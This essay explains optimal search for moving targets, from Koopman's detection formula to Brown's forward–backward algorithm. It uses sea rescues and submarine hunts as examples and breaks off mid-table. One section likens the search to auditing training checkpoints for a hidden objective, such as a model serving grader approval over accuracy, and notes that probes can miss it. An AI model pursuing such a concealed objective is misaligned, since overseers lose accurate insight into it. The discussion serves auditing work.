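# Optimal search for moving targets and auditing models across training checkpoints

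## The search problem, and what changes when the target moves

Search theory is the branch of operations research that studies where to look for something, and for how long, when the searcher has limited effort and any look can miss. It grew out of the US Navy's hunt for German submarines in the Second World War. Searchers have since used it to help find a lost submarine, an airliner and a treasure ship, among other things (Gurley and Stone, 2016). The simplest version of the theory assumes the target stays still. A harder version lets the target move during the search, according to a probability law the searcher knows. This version may also be relevant to the much newer problem of looking for a hidden objective in a neural network while training keeps changing the network.

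At about 3:30 in the morning on July 24, 2013, the lobsterman John Aldridge fell off the back of his boat, some 40 miles off the tip of Long Island. His partner was asleep and didn't radio the Coast Guard until 6:22. Nobody knew what time Aldridge had fallen in, so the location was unknown too. The Bulletin's *A speck in the sea* (2014), a reprint of Paul Tough's New York Times Magazine story, puts the possible area at 1,800 square miles, which the Coast Guard had to search by eye from a few aircraft and boats. The search team estimated that Aldridge could stay afloat for 19 hours at most. One helicopter crew began at about seven, and by 2:19 in the afternoon it had roughly an hour left before it had to turn back.

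The first patterns covered water almost 30 miles too far north, because the team had assumed Aldridge fell overboard before 11:30 p.m. The team shifted the search south at 8:30 a.m., after his partner found the broken handle of an ice chest and worked out what must have happened. The aircraft still kept passing a mile or more to the east of Aldridge, because the searchers assumed the current was still carrying him, but he had swum to a fishing buoy and was holding on to it. He later cut the buoy loose and swam east, and the helicopter crew spotted him just before 3 p.m. UPI's *Coast Guard rescues lobsterman lost at sea* (2013) puts his time in the water at about 12 hours.

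The mathematical model divides the sea into *cells*, the separate places the target can occupy. The *target distribution* gives the searcher's probability that the target is in each cell at a given time, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Effort* is the searcher's limited resource, here flying hours. A *search plan* assigns effort to each cell in each time period. The problem is to choose the plan with the highest chance of detection for the hours available.

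### How a look can miss

Suppose the target really is in the cell where the aircraft is looking. The usual assumption is that z hours of effort will find it with probability

1 − exp(−wz),

where w is the *detection rate*, a measure of how quickly effort in that cell turns into detection. With w equal to 1 per hour, one hour gives a 63 percent chance, two hours 86 percent and three hours 95 percent. Doubling the effort does not double the chance, since much of the second hour goes on water where the first would already have succeeded.

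The detection rate, w, is calculated from measurements. *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a review for the US National Search and Rescue Committee, explains it using "sweep width". A team that finds half of the objects in a strip 200 feet wide does as well, per mile walked, as a team that finds every object in a strip 100 feet wide and none outside it, so both have a sweep width of 100 feet. The detection rate is sweep width times speed, divided by the area of the cell. For illustration, a helicopter flying at 90 miles an hour with a sweep width of a fifth of a mile effectively sweeps 18 square miles an hour, so w is 0.5 in a cell of 36 square miles.

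The formula's main assumption is that separate looks fail independently. If a search of z hours consists of n short looks, each with a small chance wz/n of success, the chance that all n fail is (1 − wz/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−wz) as the looks get shorter. The mathematician B. O. Koopman, who founded the theory, derived the curve in 1946 for a searcher on short tracks laid at random. Straight, evenly spaced tracks do better in Koopman's analysis, so considering geometry alone, the formula tends to underestimate the chance of detection.

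Treating repeated looks as independent overstates the chance of detection when one cause can spoil every look. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, and the chance that a beacon had survived the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons either both survived or both failed, and are counted as one, a single pass misses 28 percent of the time. If passes were independent, two in a row would miss about 8 percent of the time, but the correct figure is about 21 percent, because a dead beacon is silent on every pass. The wreck was later found in water the ships had covered thoroughly, and the beacon that investigators recovered gave no signal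 when they connected it to a full battery.

### What a failed search changes

A search that finds nothing still provides information about where the target is. To update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, the searcher multiplies each cell's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a target there, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. For example, suppose the target is in cell A with probability 0.6 and in cell B with probability 0.4, the detection rate is 1 per hour in both, and the aircraft searches A for an hour without success.

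| Cell | Probability before | Chance of a miss | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

B is now the more likely cell, even though nobody has searched it. Stone and colleagues applied the same method to the airliner, using 75,000 possible wreck positions instead of two cells and accounting for four failed searches in turn. They also drew a second map, assuming that neither beacon had worked. The wreck lay in one of that map's high-probability areas.

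### The best allocation when the target stays put

Spending the whole hour in A was not quite the best use of it. For a target that does not move, the best effort in each cell is

z = max(0, ln(w·g/λ)/w),

where g is the cell's probability and λ (lambda) is a single number, the same for all cells, set so that the effort adds up to the hours available.

The product w·g is the chance of detection per hour when the searcher first enters the cell, and this return falls as the searcher spends more time there. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, calls the return the "attractiveness" of adding more effort. The searcher starts in the cell with the highest return and stays until that return drops to the second-best cell's. The searcher then divides time between the two so that their returns fall together, and adds other cells as the shared return drops to theirs.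 λ is the shared return when the hours run out. Cells whose initial return is below λ get no time, which is why the formula contains a zero.

Suppose the target is in cell A with probability 0.6 and cell B with probability 0.4, and the searcher has one hour. The optimal plan spends the first 24 minutes in A and splits the other 36 evenly, for a total of 42 minutes in A and 18 in B. Its chance of finding the target is 40.6 percent, compared with 37.9 percent for spending the full hour in A. If this search fails too, the target is equally likely to be in either cell.

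Unequal detection rates make the result less obvious. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, works out the case of two equally likely cells with detection rates of 1 and 2 per hour. Under the resulting formulas, the first 21 minutes all go to the easier cell. Once the budget passes about an hour and 23 minutes, however, the harder cell gets more search time in total, because by then the search would probably have found a target in the easier cell but could more easily have missed one in the harder cell.

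"Best" here means best by the searcher's own probabilities. In the one-hour example, the plan has a 50 percent chance of success if the target is in A and only 26 percent if it is in B. Hong shows that another plan can have a higher true chance of success throughout, but that no method can reliably identify it in advance, because the plan with the highest true chance puts all its effort where the target actually is. Aldridge's searchers were in this position at eight in the morning, when their patterns followed sensibly from a map that was wrong.

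### What motion adds

Once the target can move, the searcher also needs a *motion law*, which gives the probabilities that the target moves from one cell to another between time periods. The common choice is a Markov chain, in which these probabilities depend only on where the target is now. They may also differ from hour to hour. Suppose that in each hour a target in A has a 30 percent probability of drifting into B, and a target in B stays there. After the failed hour in A, the probabilities for the target's location were 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B. By the next hour they are 0.25 and 0.75, which reflects both the failed search and the drift.

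The Markov assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because a cell can represent the target's condition as well as its location. For example, "adrift here" and "holding a buoy here" can be separate cells with different probabilities for where the target goes next. But whoever builds the model has to think of including these conditions.

Motion usually spreads the probability out. *Numerical Optimization of Search for a Moving Target* (Stone, Brown and colleagues, 1978) describes a target that heads roughly south at an uncertain speed. If nobody searches, the most likely three-mile square holds 6.3 percent of the probability in the first hour and 2.5 percent by the eighth, so an hour of flying over the best square becomes less likely to find the target.

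Motion can also carry the target somewhere harder to search. In a variant of the earlier example, the target is again in cell A with probability 0.6 and cell B with probability 0.4. A target in A stays there, but one in B drifts under a fog bank after the first hour and can't be seen from then on. The aircraft has two hours and must spend each hour in a single cell. If the crew searches A first because it is likelier, the only useful choice for the second hour is to search A again, and the total chance of finding the target is 52 percent. Searching B first and then A raises that chance to 63 percent. If the target were stationary, searching A and then B would work just as well as searching B and then A.

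The value of each look now depends on both earlier and later looks, which makes the moving-target problem hard. A searcher with a stationary target can follow the allocation rule from minute to minute, and the plan for one hour is the beginning of the plan for two. Stone, Brown and colleagues point out that with a moving target, the best plan for eight hours generally doesn't begin with the best plan for four. Stone recalls in an INFORMS article (2017) that researchers could at first find optimal plans only for special kinds of motion, such as a Markov chain with two cells. Scott Brown overcame this limit by finding a condition that each period's effort must be the best allocation for a stationary target, given that the search fails in every other period, including future ones.

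The model is also limited by its assumption that the searcher can put any amount of effort anywhere in any period, with no travel time. Stone, Brown and colleagues consider this reasonable for aircraft looking for a person in a life raft, but not for one submarine hunting another.

### From the sea to a network in training

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. *Training* sets these weights. A program repeatedly runs the network on examples or tasks, scores the results, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The network's behaviour results from these accumulated adjustments rather than being written in advance, and it can keep changing for as long as training continues.

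A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they can restart after a failure or compare an earlier version with a later one. A series of checkpoints records the model only at certain moments, though it was also changing between them. An auditor can go back and search an old checkpoint again, which is a large difference from searching at sea, where nobody can search the water as it was the day before.

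An *internal objective* is an aim that a model's behaviour serves, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Suppose developers reward a model whenever a human grader approves of its answer. Training might produce a model whose behaviour serves accuracy, or one whose behaviour serves the grader's approval. The two models would give different answers only where graders cannot spot mistakes, so an objective can stay hidden even if the model does nothing to conceal it.

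A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, records the activations at some layer, and fits a simple formula, often just a weighted sum, that separates the two groups. The formula then scores new material. A probe can miss its target, as an observer in a helicopter can. It can also raise false alarms, which the basic search model leaves out. Aldridge's searchers also had false alarms, from sea turtles and foil balloons, but they could turn the helicopter round and look. A high probe score may be much harder to check.

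An auditor might treat a hidden objective as a target that moves between checkpoints. Effort would be measured in audit hours, and the detection rate would be how quickly those hours expose an objective in a given cell. The target may not exist, and *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (2024) notes that one extra cell can stand for "no target". If the odds start even and an audit that would catch a real objective 80 percent of the time finds nothing, the probability that there is none rises to 83 percent. Three such audits would raise it to 99 percent if their misses were independent. But if the probe cannot detect that kind of objective, the second and third audits add no evidence.

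The motion law is the larger gap. In Scientific American's *How Are People Lost at Sea Found?*, a Coast Guard expert describes 20 years of experiments on how people, life rafts and oil drums drift. An auditor would need similar measurements for training, giving the probability that an objective moves from one cell to another between consecutive checkpoints. To measure these probabilities, someone must first define the cells, because an objective's "location" could mean several things.

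## Modelling the motion and computing the best plan

A motion law amounts to a list of paths, each with a probability. A path gives the target's cell in period 1, in period 2, and so on up to the last period, T. If the target follows a particular path, the only effort that counts is the effort in the cells on that path at the times when the target is there. Separate looks are independent in this model, so the chances of a miss multiply. The whole search misses a target on that path with probability

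exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_T z_T)),

where z₁ is the effort in the path's cell in period 1, w₁ is the detection rate there, and so on. Averaging this over all the paths gives the chance that the search fails. The planner wants that average as small as possible, with a fixed amount of effort to spend in each period.

A target moving among 100 cells over eight periods has 10¹⁶ possible paths, too many to go through one at a time. The planner therefore needs a description of the motion that is compact enough to compute with but still close to how the target really moves.

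### Describing the motion

A single Markov chain is the most compact model of the motion. For 100 cells, it needs a starting distribution and a table of 100 × 100 transition probabilities, or one such table per period if the motion changes over time. With this model, all later calculations are exact and fast.

The chain has no memory of the target's earlier movement. In one example in their 1978 report, Brown and colleagues model a submarine that has recently been lost from contact and draws a new course and speed every hour. A real submarine might well hold its speed. If the hourly draws are independent, fast and slow hours partly cancel, and the uncertainty in distance travelled grows only with the square root of time. If the submarine picks one speed and keeps it, the uncertainty grows in proportion to time and is 2.8 times as large after eight hours. The planner can restore the memory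 by making heading and speed part of the cell, but this greatly enlarges the model. Twelve possible headings alone turn 100 cells into 1,200, and the table of transitions grows from 10,000 entries to 1.44 million, though most of them are zero.

A weighted mixture of chains suits a target whose motion could follow one of a few distinct *scenarios*. Each scenario is a chain with its own starting distribution and transitions, and the scenario weights add up to 1. For illustration, the search for the lobsterman John Aldridge might have given 80 percent to "drifting" and 20 percent to "holding on to a buoy". If the first search had a 70 percent chance of finding a drifting man and no chance of finding one at a buoy, its failure would raise the weight on the buoy scenario from 20 to 45 percent. A failed search therefore shifts belief between scenarios as well as between places, which a single chain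 over positions can't do. The mixture takes roughly as much computation as running one chain per scenario, but thinking of the scenarios and defending their weights is harder.

Sometimes the planner also knows something about where the target will be later, as when a submarine has to pass through a strait. A *pinned* chain is an ordinary chain adjusted so that the target has a specified distribution at certain later times as well as at the start. The drifting target from earlier starts in A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and moves from A to B with probability 0.3 in an hour, so its probability of being in A an hour later is 0.42. To make that probability 0.3 instead, the drift probability must be 0.5. No adjustment can make it 0.7, because the target never moves from B to A.

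It matters where the later information came from. In the example just given, the planner fixed both distributions outright. A sensor reading is different, because it is evidence to combine with the chain. If the reading an hour later is twice as likely when the target is in B as when it is in A, then the probability that the target *started* in A falls from 0.6 to 0.49, and the drift probability rises to 0.46. Brown and colleagues allow either kind of input at either end. When the planner fixes both distributions, their program has to find two sets of weights, one for the starting cells and one for the final cells. It adjusts each set in turn to match its own distribution, and repeats until neither changes much. They had no proof that this converges, though it worked in their examples. (Statisticians know the same procedure as iterative proportional fitting.)

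Pinning lets the planner use geography or a later sighting without rebuilding the chain by hand, but a wrong pin distorts the modelled motion at every earlier step. If the final distribution is narrower than the chain would otherwise produce, the target's last few moves must all be biased toward the middle. An auditor who had measured how common an objective was at two checkpoints, with only a rough idea of what happened between them, would face much the same calculation.

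The most flexible way to describe the target's motion is with a large set of simulated paths, or *particles*, each with a weight. The paths can follow any motion a programmer can simulate, such as that of a boat that holds its course for a random time and then picks a new one. The target can move through continuous space, and the program looks up which cell it is in only when assigning effort. The US Navy's planning programs generated paths of this kind in the 1970s, and the Coast Guard's present system also relies on particles.

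The drawback is sampling noise. With 10,000 equally weighted paths, a cell that truly holds 1 percent of the probability receives about 100 of them, give or take 10. An optimiser cannot distinguish that scatter from real structure, so it allocates some effort to noise and tends to slightly overstate its plan's detection probability. Brown and colleagues used 10,000 paths, still found considerable variation in their maps, and planned to try smoothing. The program was also slower than the one for chains. They recommend using a mixture of chains if it represents the motion well, and simulated paths if it doesn't.

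### What planners could solve before 1976

For a long time, models of target motion were much more advanced than the methods for planning searches with them. *The Optimal Search Plan for a Moving Target Minimizing the Expected Risk* (Iida and Hozaki, 1988) traces the early work. In 1970 Pollock found optimal plans for a target moving between two regions as a Markov chain, and Dobbie then studied the same two-region problem in continuous time. *Optimal Search of a Moving Target* extends the setting to any number of boxes, but characterises the best strategy only for special types of transition table.

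Planners could also handle some cases of "conditionally deterministic" motion, where all the randomness comes at the start, as when a target picks a course and speed at random and then follows them exactly. In a 1946 report, B. O. Koopman had worked out where a target fleeing at a known speed on an unknown course would be at each later time, and had suggested some reasonable search plans. But according to Brown and colleagues, nobody had found the optimal plans in the three decades since.

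In the early 1970s, Hellman published conditions that any optimal plan must meet when the target diffuses at random. Lawrence Stone, who worked on search theory at the consulting firm Daniel H. Wagner, Associates, recalls in the INFORMS article that he and others couldn't use such conditions to construct actual plans.

The solution came partly through peer review. Alan Washburn, of the Naval Postgraduate School, had a condition for a simple target moving along a line. Stone, who refereed the paper, suggested trying a general Markov chain, but Washburn replied that he didn't see how. Stone then suggested to his colleague Scott Brown that the problem might be solvable by convex programming, a standard family of methods for minimising bowl-shaped functions. Brown found a faster method, which solves the problem one period at a time and treats the target as stationary within each period. He submitted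 the result to *Operations Research* and waited more than two years for the referees. The journal accepted the paper shortly after he presented the work at a NATO conference in 1979.

### Brown's condition

For any search plan and period t, let G(j, t) be the probability that the target is in cell j in period t and that the searches in all other periods, including later ones, miss it. Rescaled to add up to 1 over the cells, these probabilities give the target's distribution in period t, conditional on the searches in all other periods failing.

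Brown (1980), in *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space*, states that a plan has the highest possible chance of detection if and only if, in every period t, its allocation is the best one for a stationary target with the distribution G(·, t).

The planner can condition on the later searches failing without knowing whether they will, because the plan already specifies what those searches are. The planner can therefore work out how likely each of them is to find a target that is in cell j in period t. If a later search will probably find the target anyway, effort in cell j in period t adds little, so G is smaller there.

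The proof that an optimal plan must meet the condition is short. The target is in exactly one cell in period t, and looks in different periods are independent, so the chance that the whole search fails is

Σ over j of G(j, t) · exp(−w(j)·z(j, t)).

Apart from the scale, this is the failure probability for a stationary target with distribution G(·, t). None of the G(j, t) depends on what the searcher does in period t. If another allocation of the same effort did better against that stationary target, using it in period t and leaving the other periods unchanged would lower the sum and so raise the chance of detection. An optimal plan can't be improved, so in every period it must allocate that period's effort in the best way against the corresponding stationary target.

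The converse, that a plan is optimal if no change to a single period improves it, is harder to prove, because changing two periods together might still improve the plan. Brown and colleagues rule this out in the sixth chapter of their report. Their proof uses the fact that the detection probability is a concave function of the plan, meaning that its slope never increases along a straight line from one plan to another. If a plan that meets the condition is shifted very slightly toward a rival plan, the total effect is the sum of the effects in the separate periods. None of those can be positive, because each period's allocation is already the best. The detection probability therefore starts out flat or falling, and since its slope never increases, it can't rise above its starting value, so the rival is no better.

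In this model, the best plan fixed before the search begins does as well as any plan that adapts along the way. While the search continues, the searcher learns only that it has failed so far, and the plan already assumes that. Real searches can turn up other evidence. When Aldridge's partner found the broken ice-chest handle, the target distribution changed, and the right response was to compute a new plan from the new distribution.

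### The forward–backward algorithm

Brown's condition suggests starting with a plan, re-optimizing one period at a time by solving the stationary problem, and cycling through the periods until the plan stops changing. This is practical only if G is quick to compute. For a Markov chain, G is the product of two simpler quantities.

The forward quantity, R(j, t), is the probability that the target reaches cell j in period t without any earlier search detecting it. In period 1 it equals the initial target distribution. After that,

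R(j, t) = Σ over i of R(i, t−1) · exp(−w(i)·z(i, t−1)) · M(i→j),

where M(i→j) is the motion law's probability of moving from cell i to cell j. To be in j undetected, the target must have been in some cell i undetected, escaped the search there, and then moved to j.

The backward quantity, S(j, t), is the probability that a target now in cell j will escape all the searches after period t. In the last period no searches remain, so S is 1 in every cell. Before that,

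S(j, t) = Σ over k of M(j→k) · exp(−w(k)·z(k, t+1)) · S(k, t+1).

Because the chain has no memory, G(j, t) = R(j, t) · S(j, t). The products don't need rescaling, because multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change the best allocation. The full algorithm is as follows.

1. Start with any plan. The usual choice is the empty one, with no effort anywhere.
2. Work backward from the last period and compute S for every cell and period under the current plan.
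3. Set R in period 1 to the initial target distribution.
4. Go forward through the periods. In each one, multiply R by S, assign the period's effort by the stationary allocation rule, and use the new allocation to compute R for the next period.
5. Compute the plan's detection probability. If it has risen by less than some small tolerance since the last pass, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The backward values stay correct throughout step 4, because S in period t depends only on later periods, and the forward sweep hasn't changed those yet. So each pass needs one sweep in each direction. With 100 cells and eight periods, a sweep takes at most 70,000 transition terms instead of 10¹⁶ paths.

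On the first pass from an empty plan, there are no later searches, so S is 1 everywhere. G is then the distribution given that the earlier searches have failed, and each period's effort goes where it is most likely to succeed immediately. The result is the myopic plan, and the method starts to look ahead only on the second pass.

Each step replaces one period's allocation with the best available, so it can't lower the detection probability. Because the probability can't exceed 1, the gains must shrink toward zero and the procedure stops. Brown and colleagues show that the successive plans have a limiting plan that no single-period step can improve. Each period's best stationary allocation is unique under the exponential formula, so the limiting plan must already use it. The plan therefore meets Brown's condition, which makes it optimal. In the three chain examples for which they list successive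 passes, the third decimal place stopped changing after the second pass.

Other motion models need small changes to the computation. With several scenarios, the program computes R and S separately for each one, multiplies them, and takes the weighted sum of the products. Averaging R and S before multiplying would combine one scenario's past with another's future. For a pinned chain, the program includes the extra weights in the transition probabilities. The rows then no longer add up to 1, which is harmless because only proportions matter.

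Simulated paths make R and S unnecessary. Each path's weight is its starting weight multiplied by its chance of escaping detection under the whole current plan. To revise period t, the program divides out that period's escape factor and adds up the weights of the paths in each cell during that period, which gives G. It then reallocates the effort and multiplies the new factors back in. At the end of a pass, the weights add up to the chance that the search fails. The method converges here too, but to the best plan for the sample of paths.

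### A worked example

In the earlier example, the target either stays in A (probability 0.6) or starts in B and moves after the first hour to C, the water under a fog bank (probability 0.4). The crew still has one unit of effort in each of two hours and a detection rate of 1 in A and B, but it can now split each hour's effort between cells.

| Pass | Hour | Cell | R | S | R·S | New effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
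| 1 | 1 | A | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 1 | B | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.297 |
| 1 | 2 | A | 0.297 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2 | C | 0.297 | 1.000 | 0.297 | none possible |
| 2 | 1 | A | 0.600 | 0.368 | 0.221 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 0.490 | 1.000 | 0.490 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 2 | C | 0.180 | 1.000 | 0.180 | none possible |

The first pass gives the myopic plan. In the first hour it puts 0.703 of the effort into A and 0.297 into B, so that if the search fails, the target is equally likely to be in either cell. In the second hour it can only search A. A target that began in A goes undetected in both hours with probability exp(−1.703), and one that began in B with probability exp(−0.297). Weighted by the target's probability of starting in each cell, these give a failure probability of 0.109 + 0.297 = 0.406, so the search succeeds with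 probability 0.594.

The backward sweep then accounts for the second hour. A target in A during the first hour will face a full hour of searching in the second, which it escapes with probability S = exp(−1) = 0.368. A target in B will face no further search, so S is 1. Multiplying by R gives 0.221 for A and 0.400 for B, so B is now the better place to look, even though the target is more likely to be in A. The new plan spends 0.203 of the first hour in A and 0.797 in B. The second hour's plan does not change, and the chance of detection rises to 0.640. A third pass gives the same backward values and leaves the plan unchanged, so the plan meets Brown's condition and is optimal.

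The escape to C does not reduce the crew's chance of detecting the target if they plan for it. Suppose they could search C as easily as the other cells. The target has two possible paths, A to A and B to C, and the crew could search either path in either hour, so only the division of the two units between the paths would matter. This is a stationary problem with two cells, and the allocation rule gives 1.203 units to the first path and 0.797 to the second, for a detection probability of 0.640. Any plan for the original search would also be allowed in this easier one, so no plan for the original can exceed 0.640. The optimal plan reaches that probability by spending all 0.797 units for the B path in the first hour, before the target can escape to C. The myopic plan falls 4.6 percentage points short because it spends too much of the first hour's effort on A, which could also be searched in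 the second hour.

The ceiling is reachable only because the B path should get 0.797 units, which is less than the one unit available in the first hour. If the probabilities are reversed, with 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, the B path should get 1.203 units, which is more than the first hour has. The best plan then spends the whole first hour on B and the whole second hour on A, for a detection probability of 0.632. The fog bank therefore lowers the best achievable detection probability by a little under one percentage point.

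### How close a plan is to the best one

A small gain on the last pass is a reasonable sign that the algorithm has nearly finished, but it doesn't prove it, because the gains are also small when the algorithm is improving slowly. Any plan the searcher can carry out gives a lower bound on the best detection probability. *An Upper Bound Useful in Optimizing Search for a Moving Target* (Washburn, 1981) addresses the problem by showing how the successive plans can also be used to compute upper bounds.

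The concavity argument above gives one bound of this type. Let D(j, t) be the rate at which the detection probability rises with a little extra effort in cell j in period t:

D(j, t) = w(j) · G(j, t) · exp(−w(j)·z(j, t)).

Since the detection probability is concave, no plan can gain more than it would if these rates stayed constant as effort moved. At constant rates, the gain in each period would be largest if all the effort went to the cell with the highest D. The gain in that period is therefore at most the period's total effort times the highest D, minus the sum of D·z under the current plan.

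For the myopic plan in the example, D in the first hour is 0.109 in A and 0.297 in B. The possible gain is 0.132 in the first hour and zero in the second, so after one pass the best detection probability is known to lie between 0.594 and 0.726. After the second pass, D is 0.180 in both A and B, the possible gain is zero, and the two bounds meet at 0.640. In a large problem, the planner can stop when the remaining gap is too small to be worth more computer time.

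### Wider versions, and where the guarantee stops

Stone extended the condition in work published in 1979, most of which also appears in the 1978 report. The result covers almost any random motion, with space and time each either continuous or discrete. The chance of detection no longer has to follow the exponential formula. It can be any smooth function of the total effort that has fallen on the target along its path, provided that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. This covers searches where the sensor's quality is uncertain, so that looks in different periods no longer fail independently. The general condition is that, in each period, D must be equal in every cell that receives effort and no higher in the cells that receive none. D is then no longer a simple product of failure probabilities, and the stationary problem in each step takes more computing.

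Washburn (1983), in *Search for a Moving Target*, generalised the goal and gave the method its usual name, the Forward And Backward or FAB algorithm. Stone, Royset and Washburn (2016), in *Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Space and Time*, accordingly present Brown's version as a special case of it. (Iida and Hozaki point out that Iida had already used essentially the same algorithm in a numerical example, so the credit may belong in more than one place.)

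One such goal is to keep the search short. Vaillaud, Hanen and colleagues, in *Target search with an allocation of search effort to overlapping cones* (2023), use the algorithm to minimise the average number of periods until the search finds the target or runs out of time. The choice of goal can reverse the ranking of plans. In the fog-bank example, the plan with the best final chance of success finds the target in the first hour 33 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for the myopic plan, so it runs for an average of 1.67 hours rather than 1.59. A crew that cares mainly about speed should prefer the myopic plan, although it fails more often in the end.

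Brown and colleagues also consider a searcher who has a fixed total of effort and can use it at any time. The allocation rule then uses one value of λ for all periods, whereas the standard problem has a separate value for each. Their proposed algorithm, which they hadn't yet programmed, guesses λ, runs the passes, and raises or lowers the guess until the plan uses exactly the effort available. Choosing when to search can improve the chance of detection. In the reversed fog-bank case, moving 0.203 units of effort from the second hour to the first raises the detection probability from 0.632 back to 0.640. An auditor with a fixed number of hours and every checkpoint saved on disk looks more like this searcher than like a helicopter crew.

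The plan is guaranteed to be optimal only if effort can be finely divided. Suppose a target is equally likely to start in A or B and switches cells after the first hour. The detection rate is 1 in A and 1.2 in B, and the crew must spend each hour entirely in one cell. Searching A both times covers both possible paths and succeeds 63 percent of the time. Changing either hour to B puts both searches on the same path and lowers the chance to 44 percent. Searching A both times therefore passes the one-period-at-a-time test, even though searching B both times would succeed 70 percent of the time. An algorithm that starts from the A plan never leaves it. If the crew could divide the hours, the algorithm would not get stuck, because moving a few minutes of the first hour from A to B would improve the chance of success.

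For indivisible effort, Brown's condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. *On a search for a moving target* (Washburn, 1980) gives a necessary condition that is practical to compute and uses it to construct a case in which the myopic strategy is not optimal. Vaillaud and colleagues study the indivisible problem for an airborne radar, which makes a whole number of observations, each covering a cone of many cells. Because the cones overlap, even the stationary problem is hard. Vaillaud and colleagues solve it exactly with dynamic programming, or approximately by adding one observation at a time wherever it helps most. In their simulations with stationary targets, the approximate method matched the exact one 81 percent of the time, and its detection probability was never more than 0.056 lower. Either method can be used within the forward–backward passes, but with a whole number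 of observations the final plan may be only a local optimum.

Travel time causes a different problem. The proof of Brown's condition replaces one period's allocation and leaves the rest unchanged, but a searcher who needs an hour to move between cells may be unable to make that change. In the INFORMS article, Stone calls this constrained version much more difficult and credits Johannes Royset and colleagues with major progress on realistic cases.

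## When planning ahead beats searching the likeliest place

The forward–backward algorithm produces the myopic plan on its first pass and improves it on later ones, so anyone who runs it can see how much planning ahead helps by comparing the first plan with the last. Brown and colleagues report this comparison for six problems, all versions of a patrol aircraft hunting a submarine.

| Target's motion | Hours of search | Detection, myopic plan | Detection, optimal plan |
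|---|---|---|---|
| Heads roughly south, within a fan of courses | 8 | 0.803 | 0.818 |
| The same, but its final area is known | 8 | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| Flees on an unknown course from a roughly known point | 4 | 0.543 | 0.551 |
| Flees on an unknown course from somewhere in a large square | 4 | 0.492 | 0.496 |
| Takes one of two routes around an obstruction | 6 | 0.465 | 0.519 |
| Heads south or east, through water of uneven sonar quality | 4 | 0.485 | 0.577 |

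In the fan problem, the aircraft has recently lost contact with the submarine, which is somewhere in a 15-mile square and most likely near the middle. Every hour the submarine takes a new random course within 30 degrees of due south and a new random speed between 6 and 12 knots. The aircraft has 90 units of search effort an hour. One hour's effort spread evenly over the square would find the submarine 33 percent of the time.

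In the next problem, the searcher also knows that after eight hours the target will be in a similar square 60 miles to the south. This makes the target much easier to find, but planning ahead helps even less.

In the two fleeing problems, the target holds a constant speed of 10 knots on a course the searcher doesn't know. The aircraft arrives in the fourth hour and searches by dropping sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices, into the water. The gains of 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points come from simulated paths, so sampling noise may make them look larger than they are.

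The gains are larger in the last two problems, but they look more even when measured by failures instead of successes. Looking ahead cuts the chance of failure by about 8 percent in each fan problem, 10 percent with the obstruction and 18 percent with uneven sonar.

### When a target is about to get harder to find

In the obstruction problem, the target starts in a nine-mile square northwest of the obstruction. It may go south, reaching another square by the fourth hour and then taking one of a wide range of courses. Or it may go around the obstruction by the north and east, passing through known squares in the fourth and seventh hours. The eastern route is more probable. The aircraft can't search for the first two hours, then has 9 units of effort in each of the next two hours and 36 in each of the last four.

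The myopic plan puts nearly all the early effort into the eastern route, where the target is more likely to be. By the time the aircraft has more effort available, a southbound target could be anywhere in an area too large to be worth searching. The optimal plan searches only the southern route in the third and fourth hours, while a target there would still be within a small area, and then switches to the eastern route.

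The problem with uneven sonar has the same structure. The target is equally likely to go south or east, and the southern route leads into water where the sonar is an eighth as effective as in the best areas. The myopic plan begins in the east, where most of the probability lies in fairly good water. After two hours without a detection, the target is clearly more likely to have gone south, but by then a target on that route has reached the poor water, so the myopic plan still searches mostly in the east. The optimal plan searches the south first and then the east.

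Planning ahead helps when part of the probability will soon spread out or become hard to search, while the rest can be searched later. The algorithm accounts for this through the backward quantity S, the chance that a target now in a given cell will escape all later searches. If S is about the same everywhere, multiplying by it barely changes the target distribution, and the optimal plan stays close to the myopic one. If S is near 1 in some cells and much lower in others, the optimal plan can be completely different.

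A large change in the plan doesn't guarantee a large gain. When the target's final area is known, the two plans differ greatly in the first hour. The myopic plan puts 36 percent of its effort into the 16 cells around the edge of the starting square, and none into the four corners. The optimal plan puts 74 percent into those 16 cells and very little into the middle, so the search surrounds the target before closing in.

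This is because more of the target's possible paths lead down the middle of the fan than along its sides. Later searches will concentrate on the middle, so a target that starts at the edge is more likely to escape detection than one that starts in the middle. But the middle is also a good place to search in the first hour, and the myopic plan loses little by searching the sides later, so the final difference is only 0.6 percentage points.

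When the target flees in an unknown direction from a roughly known point, the optimal plan starts in the center instead of surrounding the target. It initially puts 51 percent more effort into the four central cells than the myopic plan does, because a target there is about to head outward and will soon leave the water there nearly empty. The plan then favors the eastern side for an hour and the western side for the next two. Since each possible target keeps its course, searching one side an hour later matters little as long as the aircraft gets to it.

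### The price of looking ahead

The searcher has to choose the final period before computing an optimal plan. The search problem with a known final area shows how much this choice matters. Brown and colleagues computed separate plans for it, each for a different search length, and recorded the chance of detection after each hour.

| Chance of detection by the end of | Myopic plan | Best plan for 2 hours | Best plan for 4 hours | Best plan for 8 hours |
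|---|---|---|---|---|
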